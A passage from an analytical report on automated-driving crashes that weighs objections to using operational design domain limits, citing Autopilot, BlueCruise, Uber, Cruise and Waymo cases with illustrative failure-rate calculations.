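The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. A developer has to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. The crossing lorry was a known hazardous scenario by 2016. The last row of the table lists the restriction on road type as one possible measure. The ODD therefore records the result of the analysis, and an engineer who wrote it without doing the analysis would have had little reason to exclude junctions.

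### Objection: these factors are obvious only in hindsight

The deciding factor in a crash looks obvious in the report because nobody reports the thousands of other features that caused no trouble. This objection is strong for some cases and weak for others.

The argument that designers could not have foreseen the hazard is weakest for Williston. The 2011 research project for NHTSA had already found automatic braking unreliable for crossing traffic, oncoming vehicles, poles and trees. Its report judged that carmakers were unlikely to offer braking for these situations soon, and that other technologies might suit such crashes better. The report was available to anyone designing a system for roads with junctions five years before the crash.

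There were early warnings about some of the other objects too. Volvo warned drivers about cut-outs in its 2016 XC90 manual, two years before the Culver City crash. Uber's operators regularly encountered jaywalkers, Ford had set its own speed threshold, and Waymo said it had already identified chains and gates as a weakness.

The towed pickup is different, because the collision needed several unusual conditions at once. A list of 50 unusual vehicle features contains 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible sets of three. Engineers could not test them all, and it is unfair to blame them for missing one. The Cruise crash, in which another car threw a pedestrian in front of the Cruise vehicle, is similar, although a system that planned for collisions in the next lane would not have needed to foresee the details.

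Engineers can know about a weakness without knowing how urgent it is. The 2011 report treated poles and crossing vehicles as equally important, and only later crashes showed which of them would kill people using Autopilot.

### Objection: driver-assistance systems have no binding ODD

Tesla argued that operating-domain limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, since the driver decides where to use them. In practice, nothing required the company to enforce any. On this view, asking whether an attribute would have flagged a crash makes little sense, because no binding document contained any attributes.

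Nine of the 15 rows concern Level 2 driver-assistance systems, so it is fair to test the pattern without them, and it becomes clearer. The remaining six rows, Tempe and the five for Cruise and Waymo, were all inside the declared limits, and the deciding factor is not on the standard list for any of them. But six rows are very few, and for four of them the explanation rests on the company's own brief account.

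Unlike the other six, the driver-assistance cases show what happens when a maker states a limit and leaves the driver to observe it. Ford used a map to enforce its road limit although no rule required it to, so a maker can enforce an ODD even when it isn't binding.

### Objection: broad limits would have prevented some of the crashes

Restricting Autopilot to controlled-access highways would have kept it off the roads where the Williston, Delray Beach and Warrenton crashes happened, without anyone needing to know how the camera classified trailers. If a simple restriction like this works, the operating-domain description may not need to describe objects in more detail.

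Whether an operating-domain limit works depends on how concentrated the hazard is in the driving it excludes. This can be measured by dividing the share of encounters with the hazard that the limit removes by the share of driving it removes. In an invented example, 98% of encounters with crossing lorries happen on ordinary roads, which make up 40% of the distance people drive with the system on. Excluding those roads gives a ratio of about 2.5. If 30% of encounters with stopped cars and 25% of the driving happen at night, a night ban has a ratio of 1.2, which is hardly better than using the system less often at random.

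Road access scores well because crossing traffic is concentrated on one kind of road, which a car can identify from a map. Stopped vehicles, towed pickups and people on foot are spread much more evenly across the places where the systems run. BlueCruise already had the road limit that Autopilot lacked, but its two fatal crashes happened on roads the limit allowed.

Choosing a good broad limit also takes some knowledge of the deciding factor. The NTSB could recommend limiting Autopilot to roads without crossing traffic because it knew the car did not respond to crossing traffic. Someone who believed Tesla's account of a white trailer against a bright sky might have restricted Autopilot in bright daylight instead, which would not have covered the Delray Beach crash because it happened before sunrise.

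### Objection: investigators mostly blamed supervision

In the last column of the main table, inattentive drivers, an inattentive operator and weak monitoring appear far more often than anything about perception. After inspecting the car and the scene at Warrenton, NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the lorry. If the investigators are right, better supervision would have prevented most of the crashes with human supervisors, whatever the operating-domain lists contained.

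They are probably right, but a crash of this kind happens only when both the system and the driver fail. Suppose a system misses one hazard in 10,000, and the driver fails to respond to one in 20 of those. There will be one crash per 200,000 hazards. Halving either failure rate halves the crashes, so an agency can reasonably work on whichever is easier to change. For Tesla that was the driver monitoring, where the company lagged behind its competitors.

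The two numbers also affect each other. If the system improves to one miss in 20,000 but drivers relax in response and now fail one time in ten, the crash rate stays at one in 200,000. Anyone deciding how much supervision a system needs therefore has to know what it misses, and the ODD does not include that.

The five rows for driverless taxis involve no driver who could be blamed, and the recall reports for all five describe errors in how the software detected an object, predicted its movement or responded to it.
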